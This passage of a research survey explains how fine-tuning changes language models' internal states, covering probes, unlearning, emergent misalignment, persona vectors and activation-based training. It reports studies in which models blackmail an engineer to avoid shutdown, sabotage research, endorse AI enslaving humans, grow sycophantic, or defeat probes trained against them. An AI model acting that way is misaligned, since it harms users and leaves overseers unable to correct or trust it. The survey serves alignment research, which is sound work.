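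The model may not disbelieve an implanted fact even when a probe can tell it from a genuine one. One of the probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems, and the synthetic training documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have detected the style of those documents. Including true implanted facts was meant to control for this, since a probe that only recognised synthetic text would have misclassified them.

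Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a Jacobian lens to look for internal signs of disbelief. This refinement of the logit lens estimates how activations in a middle layer will affect the final output. They fitted the lens on the original Qwen3-8B and measured how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in its readout while the model processed a statement. After fine-tuning on documents about one false fact, these words no longer appeared strongly for that fact, but still did for other false facts.

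If fine-tuning had changed how the model encodes falsity, a lens fitted on the original model should have failed for every false fact. It did not, which supports the view that fine-tuning shifted activations only for the trained fact. Like the emotion scores in Gemma, however, this result depends on which words the activations favour.

Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that relied on the fact without mentioning its source. The falsity readings stayed low, but Sutradhar and Roger caution that they had trained against one of their own behavioural measures of belief, which makes that measure harder to trust.

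### Beliefs that the training was not about

Training on documents can also change beliefs that the documents never mention. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained post-trained models on documents describing an odd behaviour, such as self-promotion, then tested what the models treated as real. Qwen3-14B put the probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company, was real at 3% before this training and 53% afterwards.

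Truth probes showed a similar loss. The gap between their average ratings for real and made-up entities shrank from 30.0 to 9.7 percentage points. The outputs suggested that the model had become too ready to believe in made-up entities, but the probe ratings changed mainly because real entities became less credible. Ratings for real entities fell from 76% to 60%, while those for made-up entities rose only from 45% to 50%. Someone who measured only the outputs would have noticed the damage but might have misjudged its form.

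The result also depended on which model was trained. When Nutter and colleagues trained the base model on the same documents and added the resulting weight change to the post-trained model, the gap shrank only to 18.6 points, although belief in the entities invented for the documents was just as strong.

Qwen's representations may have changed as well. Probes trained on the original model became much worse at telling real entities from fictional ones after fine-tuning, with AUC falling from 84 to 65. (AUC measures how well a classifier ranks examples, with 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking.) In Llama 3.3 70B, it fell only from 84 to 82. Qwen's drop could mean that the concept's encoding moved, that the model's beliefs changed, or both.

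### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow training can affect a model's activations on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models, including some with false beliefs and some that gave risky advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations across the texts.

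That average difference often revealed what the training had been about. For a model trained on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, it corresponded to words such as "cat" and "kitty". The researchers also added the difference to a model's activations while it was writing. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice then wrote about high-growth stocks.

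With this information, an AI agent worked out the general topic of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

To test whether the fine-tuned models used the difference, Minder and colleagues ran each one alongside its original and replaced only the component of its activations along the difference with the original model's value. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary web text got better in two of them. The shift therefore helped with the training data and usually did harm elsewhere, as one would expect from overfitting. A loss computed only on cake recipes does not penalise a model for representing cake when it processes unrelated text.

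Adding one ordinary web page for every ten training documents greatly reduced the traces, though in one small Llama model it also weakened the implanted belief. Fine-tuning on broad chat data left little or no detectable trace. Studies of narrowly trained models may therefore make internal changes look easier to find than they are after ordinary post-training. But a method that averages over unrelated text would miss a change that appears only on relevant prompts, so the lack of a trace doesn't mean chat training didn't change the model's internal states.

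### A change of shape with few extra refusals

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) measured the overall shape of the activations, whereas the studies above all start from a concept or a direction. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion weights on helpful responses, harmless responses or a mixture. At each checkpoint, they recorded the activations at the last token of 750 prompts, which gave a cloud of 750 points.

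Persistent homology describes the shape of such a cloud of points. It connects all points within some distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records when loops appear and fill in. The loops changed most in a short burst early in training, around step 20 in Gemma 3 1B, and then stabilised.

Three of the models, all of them base models, refused only about 2–3% of harmful prompts throughout training. The refusal rate of Phi-3, which had already been through post-training, rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training data.

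The models' next-token probabilities also changed, at about the same time as the loops or slightly later, but the refusal rate was too coarse to show it. The result therefore does not show that the internals changed while the outputs stayed the same. Helpful and harmless training changed the shape in much the same way, which suggests that much of the reorganisation was a general effect of fine-tuning and had little to do with safety.

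The method also cannot show which of the three kinds of internal change took place, because it does not track any particular concept. It uses only the distances between points, so it would miss a rotation of all the points together. It would also miss a shift that moves every point equally, which is roughly what Minder and colleagues found.

### Limits of probes

A probe trained before fine-tuning can stop working afterwards even though the information it detected is still there. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) continued to train small models and found that the old probes' accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. An affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the activations, restored their accuracy in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026)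 reports that when developers train a model directly against a fixed probe, that probe can likewise stop working while a new one would still work.

But a probe can also keep working after a model's representations have changed considerably. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to later models trained from the same bases. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUC on the main test changed by less than 3 points out of 100. Geometry explains most of this, because after a rotation of 30° the old direction still captures cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups. Rotation is therefore evidence that the representation has changed, but the change may not matter for a monitor.

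A failing probe does not always mean that the model's concepts have changed. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that became less accurate when researchers added either a learned prompt or meaningless padding of the same length.

Fitting a new probe alongside the old one resolves much of this uncertainty. But if neither works, probes alone cannot establish that the concept is gone, because it may have moved to another layer or into a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

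A working probe may also be detecting something other than the intended concept. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they were partly responding to alarming language. The emotion scores in Gemma may similarly reflect the planned answer rather than an emotion. The remedy is to find cases where only one of the two is present, such as a polite request for something dangerous or a model that has to quote angry words calmly.

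Finally, even if a probe detects the right concept, the model may not use it. For example, a probe might recover the number of words in a sentence even if no later layer uses that number. To test whether the model uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Some studies intervened on the internal changes from fine-tuning to test whether they affect behaviour. In the toxicity studies, Lee and colleagues reactivated seven neurons and toxicity returned, and Yang and colleagues patched in the shifts from DPO and toxicity largely disappeared. Minder and colleagues intervened on the traces of narrow training, and Blank and colleagues did the same for subliminal learning. These studies are the best evidence that training on outputs changed something inside a model that affected its behaviour.

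The evidence on Gemma's emotions, on implanted facts and on the shape of activations consists mainly of measurements. Soligo and colleagues varied which layers DPO could change, but they did not manipulate the emotion scores themselves. An experiment like Yang's could fill this gap. Researchers would set the original Gemma's activations along the emotion directions to their post-DPO values, change nothing else, and see whether the outbursts stop. If they stopped, the internal shift would be a cause of the calmer text. If they continued, the emotion scores would have been tracking something else.

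## Indirect tests: relearning and behaviour that was not trained

Reading activations requires access to a model's internals and a concept to look for. Researchers can also learn something about the internals from behaviour alone, by comparing two models that give the same outputs on a test. If the models respond differently to the same further training, or to prompts outside the test, they must have differed internally. Engineers similarly infer hidden variables from inputs and outputs.

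In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on German recordings and then switched to French. Within 4,000 steps, the models' accuracy on German had fallen to about their accuracy on scrambled audio. By the end of training, they were about as accurate on French as models trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7%). But when the researchers then trained both groups on German, the models that had started on German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps.

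Early practice with any second language might have caused this advantage, so the researchers trained other models on English before French. The models with early German still needed 12.8% fewer steps than these. The researchers then swapped layers between models. Swapping the earliest layers, which process the raw sound, shrank the advantage the most. So those layers kept some of what they had learned from German, though a 14% reduction in steps suggests that most of it was lost.

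### Knowledge that returns after retraining

Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to delete particular knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. The obvious test is to retrain the model on the forgotten facts and see how quickly they return, though the retraining may simply teach the model those facts again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated 20th-century events. They made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The retraining facts couldn't be used to work out the others, so if the model also recovered the facts left out of retraining, the information must still have been in the weights.

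They tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Two of them scored only the model's text. One made the unwanted facts less likely while preserving other text, and the other trained the model on wrong answers. The third, called RMU, pushed the model's activations on the unwanted topics towards a random direction. The researchers kept only settings that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. They then calculated

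recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. This figure slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions had four options and a model that knew nothing would still get 25% right. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that retraining restored about 79% of its advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

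Deeb and Roger got a different result for facts they had added by fine-tuning, the birth years of invented people. After unlearning with either of the two text-based methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is close to guessing. They suspect that fine-tuning had stored these facts superficially, in line with the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found in small models. They had only one dataset of this kind, but the result suggests that unlearning methods look better than they are when tested on recently added facts.

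A low recovery rate does not prove removal either. If a model hid each fact in a different place, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. To create a difficult case, the researchers taught a model invented birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen. They then froze the first half instead, where the facts were stored, and had the model unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, at least in this artificial case.

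More recent methods resist retraining better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B with questions about cyberattacks. The original model answered 57.6% correctly. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, but retraining brought it back to 54.6%. The most robust of the new methods lowered accuracy to 25.9%, and retraining raised it only to 31.6%. That method trains on activations and avoids the few directions in which they vary most, because retraining quickly reverses changes along those directions. Retraining therefore does not always restore the knowledge, but this success depended on a loss that measured activations as well as text.

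All these results depend on how the model is retrained and on what text. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that enough retraining restored the knowledge after every unlearning method it tested, so the useful comparison is how fast the knowledge returns. In one set of runs with plain gradient descent, no model recovered anything, which could make a suppressed ability look as if it had been removed. In an experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten text restored almost everything after about 24 steps, while text that resembled the test questions had a much weaker effect.

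### A fresh student with the same teacher

In Deeb and Roger's experiments, the unlearned model's outputs may have differed from those of a model that had never known the facts. Training the outputs toward a better target might have removed the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using the best target available.

They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. The English-only model shows how a model with no knowledge of Korean responds to any text, including Korean. They then trained both the bilingual model and a network with random initial weights to copy the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, a method called distillation.

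Both students came to match their teacher almost perfectly. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each point, as someone trying to restore the ability would. The student that had started out bilingual learned Korean quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher. The same happened in a second experiment, in which a larger model had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

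The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, and differed mainly in their starting weights. The first student's head start in Korean must therefore have come from those weights, and training on outputs had not removed it. This is the two-weight example on a larger scale. The head start remained even though the training used a full set of probabilities for every token, which is much more detailed feedback than the single reward per response in RLHF.

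The students' outputs were not exactly equal, so tiny differences in the probabilities of unlikely tokens might have revealed the surviving Korean. The result also seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' finding that a model eventually lost most of its French when trained on English alone. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues left Korean text in the training data, which may have kept the Korean representations in use even though the model no longer predicted Korean well.

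Developers rarely have a model that never learned the unwanted ability, but the researchers found an imperfect substitute. They suppressed the ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a fresh student model on the suppressed model's outputs. In the arithmetic experiment, one unlearning method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. The suppressed model relearned multiplication and division quickly, but its student was much slower. With some unlearning methods, the students were nearly as slow as a model trained from the start on filtered data.

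This approach works because the unwanted ability barely affects the teacher's outputs, so the student has little to learn it from. A fresh student also lacks the shared starting weights that make subliminal learning strong.

Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it. They set

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

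and trained the damaged model to copy the outputs of the undamaged one. Here α sets how much of the old state to erase, and β sets the size of the noise. As they raised α from 0.1 to 0.8, the repaired model became more resistant to relearning but needed more training. At the strongest setting, it was as resistant as a model trained on filtered data and took 60–80% of the computing power. The noise itself mattered little, and merely shrinking all the weights could also work.

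The random updates in Luo's experiments also erased unused abilities, but slowly and as a side effect. In both cases, damage to the weights removed the ability, and training on outputs preserved or rebuilt the abilities still needed to produce those outputs.

The method worked less well on a realistic task, removing knowledge about biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma 2 2B, a model with 2 billion weights. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

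### A link that appears only after later training

Relearning tests check for remnants of an old ability. Fine-tuning can also create a new internal difference that standard tests of behaviour miss. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) produced such differences in two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B.

The researchers began by inventing characters, each with two unrelated habits. One, called Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. For each character, another model wrote 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and stories. The researchers mixed these with ordinary web text and trained the models to predict the combined text, a stage they called formation. In a second stage, they trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the habits,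 such as the rubber-duck style.

After formation alone, the models never showed the second habit in 100 test responses, and models that skipped formation did not show it after the second stage. When the second stage followed formation, the second habit appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the character and the model. For example, a model that had learned only to explain science like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships fade.

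The researchers checked that this was not a general effect of further training. When they trained Qwen on a similar habit, such as explaining science like a teacher, the second habit appeared in at most 10% of responses. When they trained it on the habit from the documents, the second habit appeared in 49% to 93%.

They could also bring out the second habit without further training, either by telling the model to adopt the first habit or by adding a direction for the first habit to its activations. Neither method worked on a Qwen model that had skipped formation.

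| Character | Habit requested | Second habit | With a prompt | With activation steering, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | 56% | 60% |
| Quanquer | Is interested in quantum mechanics | Wants to conquer humanity | 47% | 90% |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages friendships | 45% | 70% |

Hahm and colleagues tested whether steering towards the first habit also produced the second only because the two habits' directions overlapped. They removed the second habit's direction from the first before steering, and the second habit still appeared in 60% to 80% of responses at the best settings. The link must therefore be more complicated than a single shared direction.

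Links could also form in a chain. The researchers added documents about a second character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document mentioned both rubber ducks and whisky. After training only on the rubber-duck style, Qwen recommended whisky in 64% of responses. The rates for the other two characters were 71% and 100%.

The formation stage scored only next-token predictions, so this is another case of training on outputs changing a model's internal state. The change was specific enough to determine which habit later training would bring out. The test questions did not reveal it, but the right prompt did, and a question about Ducky's opinions on friendship might have too. The documents also linked the two habits more explicitly than ordinary training data usually do. Those about Acaciawl, for example, had to present a love of owls and acacias as its distinguishing trait,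 and to convey that those who prefer another animal also prefer another tree.

Once the researchers knew to look for the second habit, they could suppress it by making its responses less likely before the second stage of training. The habit then never appeared, but the relearning results are a reason not to take this as proof that the link was gone.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an unplanned effect of fine-tuning, which they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as asserting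 that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned (harmful or malicious), compared with none before the training. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

This pattern, known as emergent misalignment, shows that training on code changed something that also affects answers about other subjects, but not what that something was. In control experiments, training on secure code did not cause misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depended on the intent that the training examples implied.

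The effect also appeared in a base model, so it does not depend on earlier safety training. It varied with the answer format, and models gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python strings, a format closer to the training data.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. They fitted the autoencoder to GPT-4o's activations on part of its pretraining data and obtained 2.1 million features.

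The researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each one. Ten of them had a strong effect on misalignment. The one with the largest effect was usually active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters in the pretraining text, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

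This is good evidence that fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in a way that affects behaviour. The feature existed before the fine-tuning, became more active afterwards and changed the answers when the researchers adjusted it. It was probably not the only cause of the behaviour. Several of the other nine features were linked to sarcasm, and different kinds of bad advice activated different combinations. The autoencoder may also have missed any features that fine-tuning created, since the researchers fitted it to the model's activations on pretraining data.

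Work on other models supports the main finding. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by steering single features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant structure was present in a model before any misaligned fine-tuning, which makes it more likely that the training used structure that already existed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuning shifted activations in moderately to highly similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions.

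Wang and colleagues also showed that the internal change can come before any visible misbehaviour. They mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. When only 5% of the examples were incorrect, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, but the misalignment score was still zero, so the behavioural test alone would have missed the change. Misaligned answers appeared only once the share of incorrect examples reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject.

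A training signal much less informative than example answers could produce the same effect. The researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model received only a score for each response, yet it also became misaligned on unrelated questions. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". Because a score cannot specify a whole character, the researchers suspect that the training drew on a representation the model already had.

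About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. If fast relearning is a sign that an ability was retained, the original fine-tuning had not removed the model's ability to behave well. The quick reversal also doesn't show that the toxic persona is gone, since the feature was there before the harmful training began.

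### Good behaviour that carries over

Developers would like good behaviour to spread in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to achieve this with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Earlier versions had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 did something harmful in three such tests, one each for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

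They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This only reduced the rate of harmful actions from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with an instruction to reason carefully about ethics, and deleted the instruction before training the model on those answers. The assistant acted no better in the new answers, but it explained its reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%.

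| Training data | Size, in tokens | Harmful actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmless action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas did not improve the model's results in separate automated audits for many other kinds of misbehaviour. A developer who used this training would have lost a useful test without making the model much safer in general.

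The advice data worked better. In those conversations, a user rather than the model faced an ethical problem, and the model helped them think it through. Training on this data reduced harmful actions about as much as training on the largest set of dilemmas, which was 28 times as large, and the resulting model scored best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour.

The quality of the answers was crucial. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

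The researchers also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably, then gave them ordinary chat training. With a large, well-chosen set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution improved the models' behaviour, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

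Training on outputs can change more than the behaviour it targets, despite the failed transfer. Training on the advice, the documents and the stories was also training on outputs, and its effects did carry over. The difference was in the data. Training on dilemmas that resemble the test leaves a model free to learn a rule that works only in such dilemmas. More varied data rule out more of these narrow solutions, as in the two-weight example.

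The successful transfer is harder to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues believe the model learned the principles behind good behaviour. But it may instead have learned a habit of discussing ethics before acting, which would improve its behaviour in the tests and in many of the audits. The datasets also differed in ways other than whether they gave reasons, such as how varied and carefully written the answers were. The evidence is behavioural, so it can't settle which internal change was responsible. To find out, researchers could compare activations before and after training and then steer the model with whatever had changed, as Wang and colleagues did for misalignment.

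In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved significantly more often when it played an AI with a name other than Claude. The researchers take this as a sign that its safety training had become attached to the character of Claude, and that outside this role the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. Even after the constitution training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

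## Training with feedback from internal activations

Kutasov and colleagues had to rely on well-chosen data because their loss scored only text. A developer who can read something relevant in the activations can also include that reading in the loss or use it to change what the model learns from the loss.

### Adding activations to the loss

The usual form is

total loss = output loss + λ × activation penalty

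The output loss can be any behavioural loss, such as next-token loss, DPO loss or the negative of a reward. The activation penalty is zero when the activations meet the developer's requirement and grows as they depart from it. The weight λ sets how much task performance the developer will give up to meet the requirement, and λ = 0 is ordinary behavioural fine-tuning. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes the penalty as a way to choose among models that do the task equally well.

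In the two-weight example, a penalty on the difference between the weights would serve the same purpose as the second trained output, and a small λ would slow the correction, as a weak measurement did.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* applies this to honesty. A probe gives each token a score z, which is positive when the probe detects dishonesty, and the penalty is max(0, 1 + z). The only loss term on outputs is a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones, so the training signal for honesty comes entirely from the activations. The researchers kept updating the probes during training. On a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe, with no loss of general ability.

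The same method made Mistral 7B less harmful than DPO did when both used a small set of examples. Internal feedback therefore used the data more efficiently here, but DPO's feedback on outputs worked about as well with 5,000 pairs.

### When the outputs do not contain the answer

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested a case in which more data of the same kind would not help. They trained an image classifier on 2,066 pictures of birds. Every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so a classifier could fit the labels perfectly using only the background. After ordinary training, the classifier was right only 51.6% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

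They then penalised the classifier for relying on the background. If s(z) is the score for a class, computed from the activations z, and v is the direction for the background, one version of the penalty is

average of [(∇s · v)(z · v)]²

The first factor is how much the score would change if the activations moved along v, and the second is how far they already lie along v. With this penalty and similar ones, accuracy on the worst combination rose to between 93% and 97.7%.

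The missing information came from 128 extra pictures, which showed each of 64 birds against both backgrounds. The researchers used these pictures to find v and did not need to know which birds were waterbirds. But a developer with those pictures could also have trained the classifier to give the same answer for both versions of each bird, using a loss that scores only outputs.

An output-based substitute is harder to find in their experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The language model OLMo 3 7B becomes more sycophantic during DPO, although a judge model found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training pairs, and more often in the rejected responses than the preferred ones. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs made little difference. Fel and colleagues instead penalised the influence of a sycophancy direction on how strongly the model favours the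 preferred response. This kept sycophancy near its pre-DPO level and preserved nearly all of the improvement on other benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion weights, but several other versions of the penalty failed.

### Installing a representation

These penalties used concepts that the models already represented, whereas Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, chose where a model should represent a concept. In Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, they set aside 16 of the 3,072 activations per token at each layer as flags for dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. A flag should have a fixed positive value if the model needs the concept for what it is writing, and zero otherwise. For example, a question about the world's most popular pet should turn on the flag for dogs even if the word "dog" never appears.

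Training had two stages. Ye and Cui first wrote the correct values into the flags at every layer while the model learned to predict text, which gave it a chance to start using them. They then stopped supplying the values and added a second term to the next-token loss, with a weight that rose over time:

position loss = average over layers and flag dimensions of (actual value − target value)²

After training, the flags were reliable from the fifth layer onwards, and changing them changed the text. When the researchers asked for a funny story and switched on the flags for animals, dogs and programming, the model wrote about a dog learning to code. With the animals flag on and the dogs flag off, it wrote about owls and squirrels.

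The model's own representations in the other 3,056 dimensions got weaker, even though the second loss rewarded the model only for writing correct flags and so left it free to keep using those representations. Probes without access to the flags detected the five concepts with 71.9% accuracy on average, compared with 82.3% for probes on the whole original model. For finance, which had no flag, accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%. Ye and Cui argue that the representations weakened because a second copy of a concept wastes space the model could use for something else. The first stage probably helped too, since it supplied perfect flags before the model could produce its own.

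This training changed the model's representations in 16 dimensions the researchers chose, whereas an output loss does not specify which dimensions to use. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose only slightly, from 11.04 to 11.16, though it reached 12.22 when they reserved 128 dimensions. However, the evidence for control consists mostly of a handful of stories. The old representations also did not disappear, since probes outside the flags could still detect programming with 93.2% accuracy.

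### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and evil. Lambert explains that finding one requires only a plain-English description of the trait. An automated process uses the description to obtain responses that show the trait and responses that do not. The persona vector v is the usual difference in average activations between the two groups. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these directions form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training.

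A persona vector can also measure what fine-tuning has done:

shift = (average activation after − average activation before) · v / |v|

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this number to predict changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning can act like adding a constant vector to the activations, and if that vector points along v, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering the model towards the trait. But training does not always work this way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* discusses a comparison on a 32-billion-weight model fine-tuned on insecure code. Activations moved along the direction of a misaligned persona when training updated only small added matrices, but not when it updated all the weights on the same data. A shift that predicts a trait well after one kind of training may therefore predict it badly after another.

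Preventative steering aims to keep a model from acquiring a trait by adding the vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. A small example shows why this can work. Suppose that matching some sycophantic training data requires an activation of 3 along the sycophancy vector, and the model starts at 0. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change until they supply the 3. If researchers add the 3 themselves, fitting the data no longer requires the weights to supply any of it, and the activation returns to 0 when the vector is removed. If they add only 2, the weights change to supply 1. If they subtract 2, the weights have to supply 5. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a case in which subtracting a vector during training backfired, though with only one run per condition.

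The loss in preventative steering still depends only on the outputs, but the researchers use what they know about the activations to change how training on that loss updates the weights.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative steering on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. When the models were fine-tuned on data that showed a trait, their scores for that trait rose to between 89% and 100%. With steering at its strongest setting, sycophancy scores were still 28% in Llama 3.1 8B and 60% and 76% in the two Qwen models. Hallucination scores were 70% or more in all three.

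Steering also changed behaviour it was not aimed at. In the smaller Qwen model, the hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, a far bigger effect than it had on hallucination. Part of this drop may have come from restoring refusals that the hallucination data seemed to have weakened. In Llama, sycophancy steering raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark, while unsafe answers became rarer on another. Scores on a general-knowledge test barely moved in any of these runs, so a developer who checked only for lost ability would have missed the changes. Each result comes from a single run.

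### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the unwanted direction away during training instead of supplying it. At chosen layers, it replaces each activation h with

h − (h · v)v

where v has length 1. Later layers then receive nothing along v from that point, and the model has to learn the task without it. The loss is again an ordinary output loss.

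Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, compare this method with their own for teaching a model the narrow task of writing insecure code without the broad misalignment that usually comes with it. They object that ablation also removes legitimate uses of the direction, which the model may need for the task.

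Their alternative starts with an ordinary fine-tuning run, from which they extract the strongest pattern in the change to each weight matrix. They then discard that model and repeat the run from the beginning, removing the pattern from every gradient. The model keeps whatever it already represented, but training cannot easily build on it. The method does not require anyone to name the unwanted concept.

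| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code, the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Gradient projection looks clearly better here, but it depends on the unwanted trait being the strongest pattern in the weight change. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets for which this was plausible. On a messier problem, gradient projection only partly removed the unwanted effect. Fine-tuning a small model on mostly right-leaning financial advice from Reddit raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other political topics by 13.7 percentage points, and gradient projection reduced that rise to 6.1 points.

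### Steering activations at run time

All these methods change the weights, whereas activation steering acts only while the model runs. In the run-time control problem, the control input is then steering, which acts directly on the state, instead of the prompt. *VSPO* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses steering during reinforcement learning to vary the model's behaviour, and training then makes the change persist in the weights.

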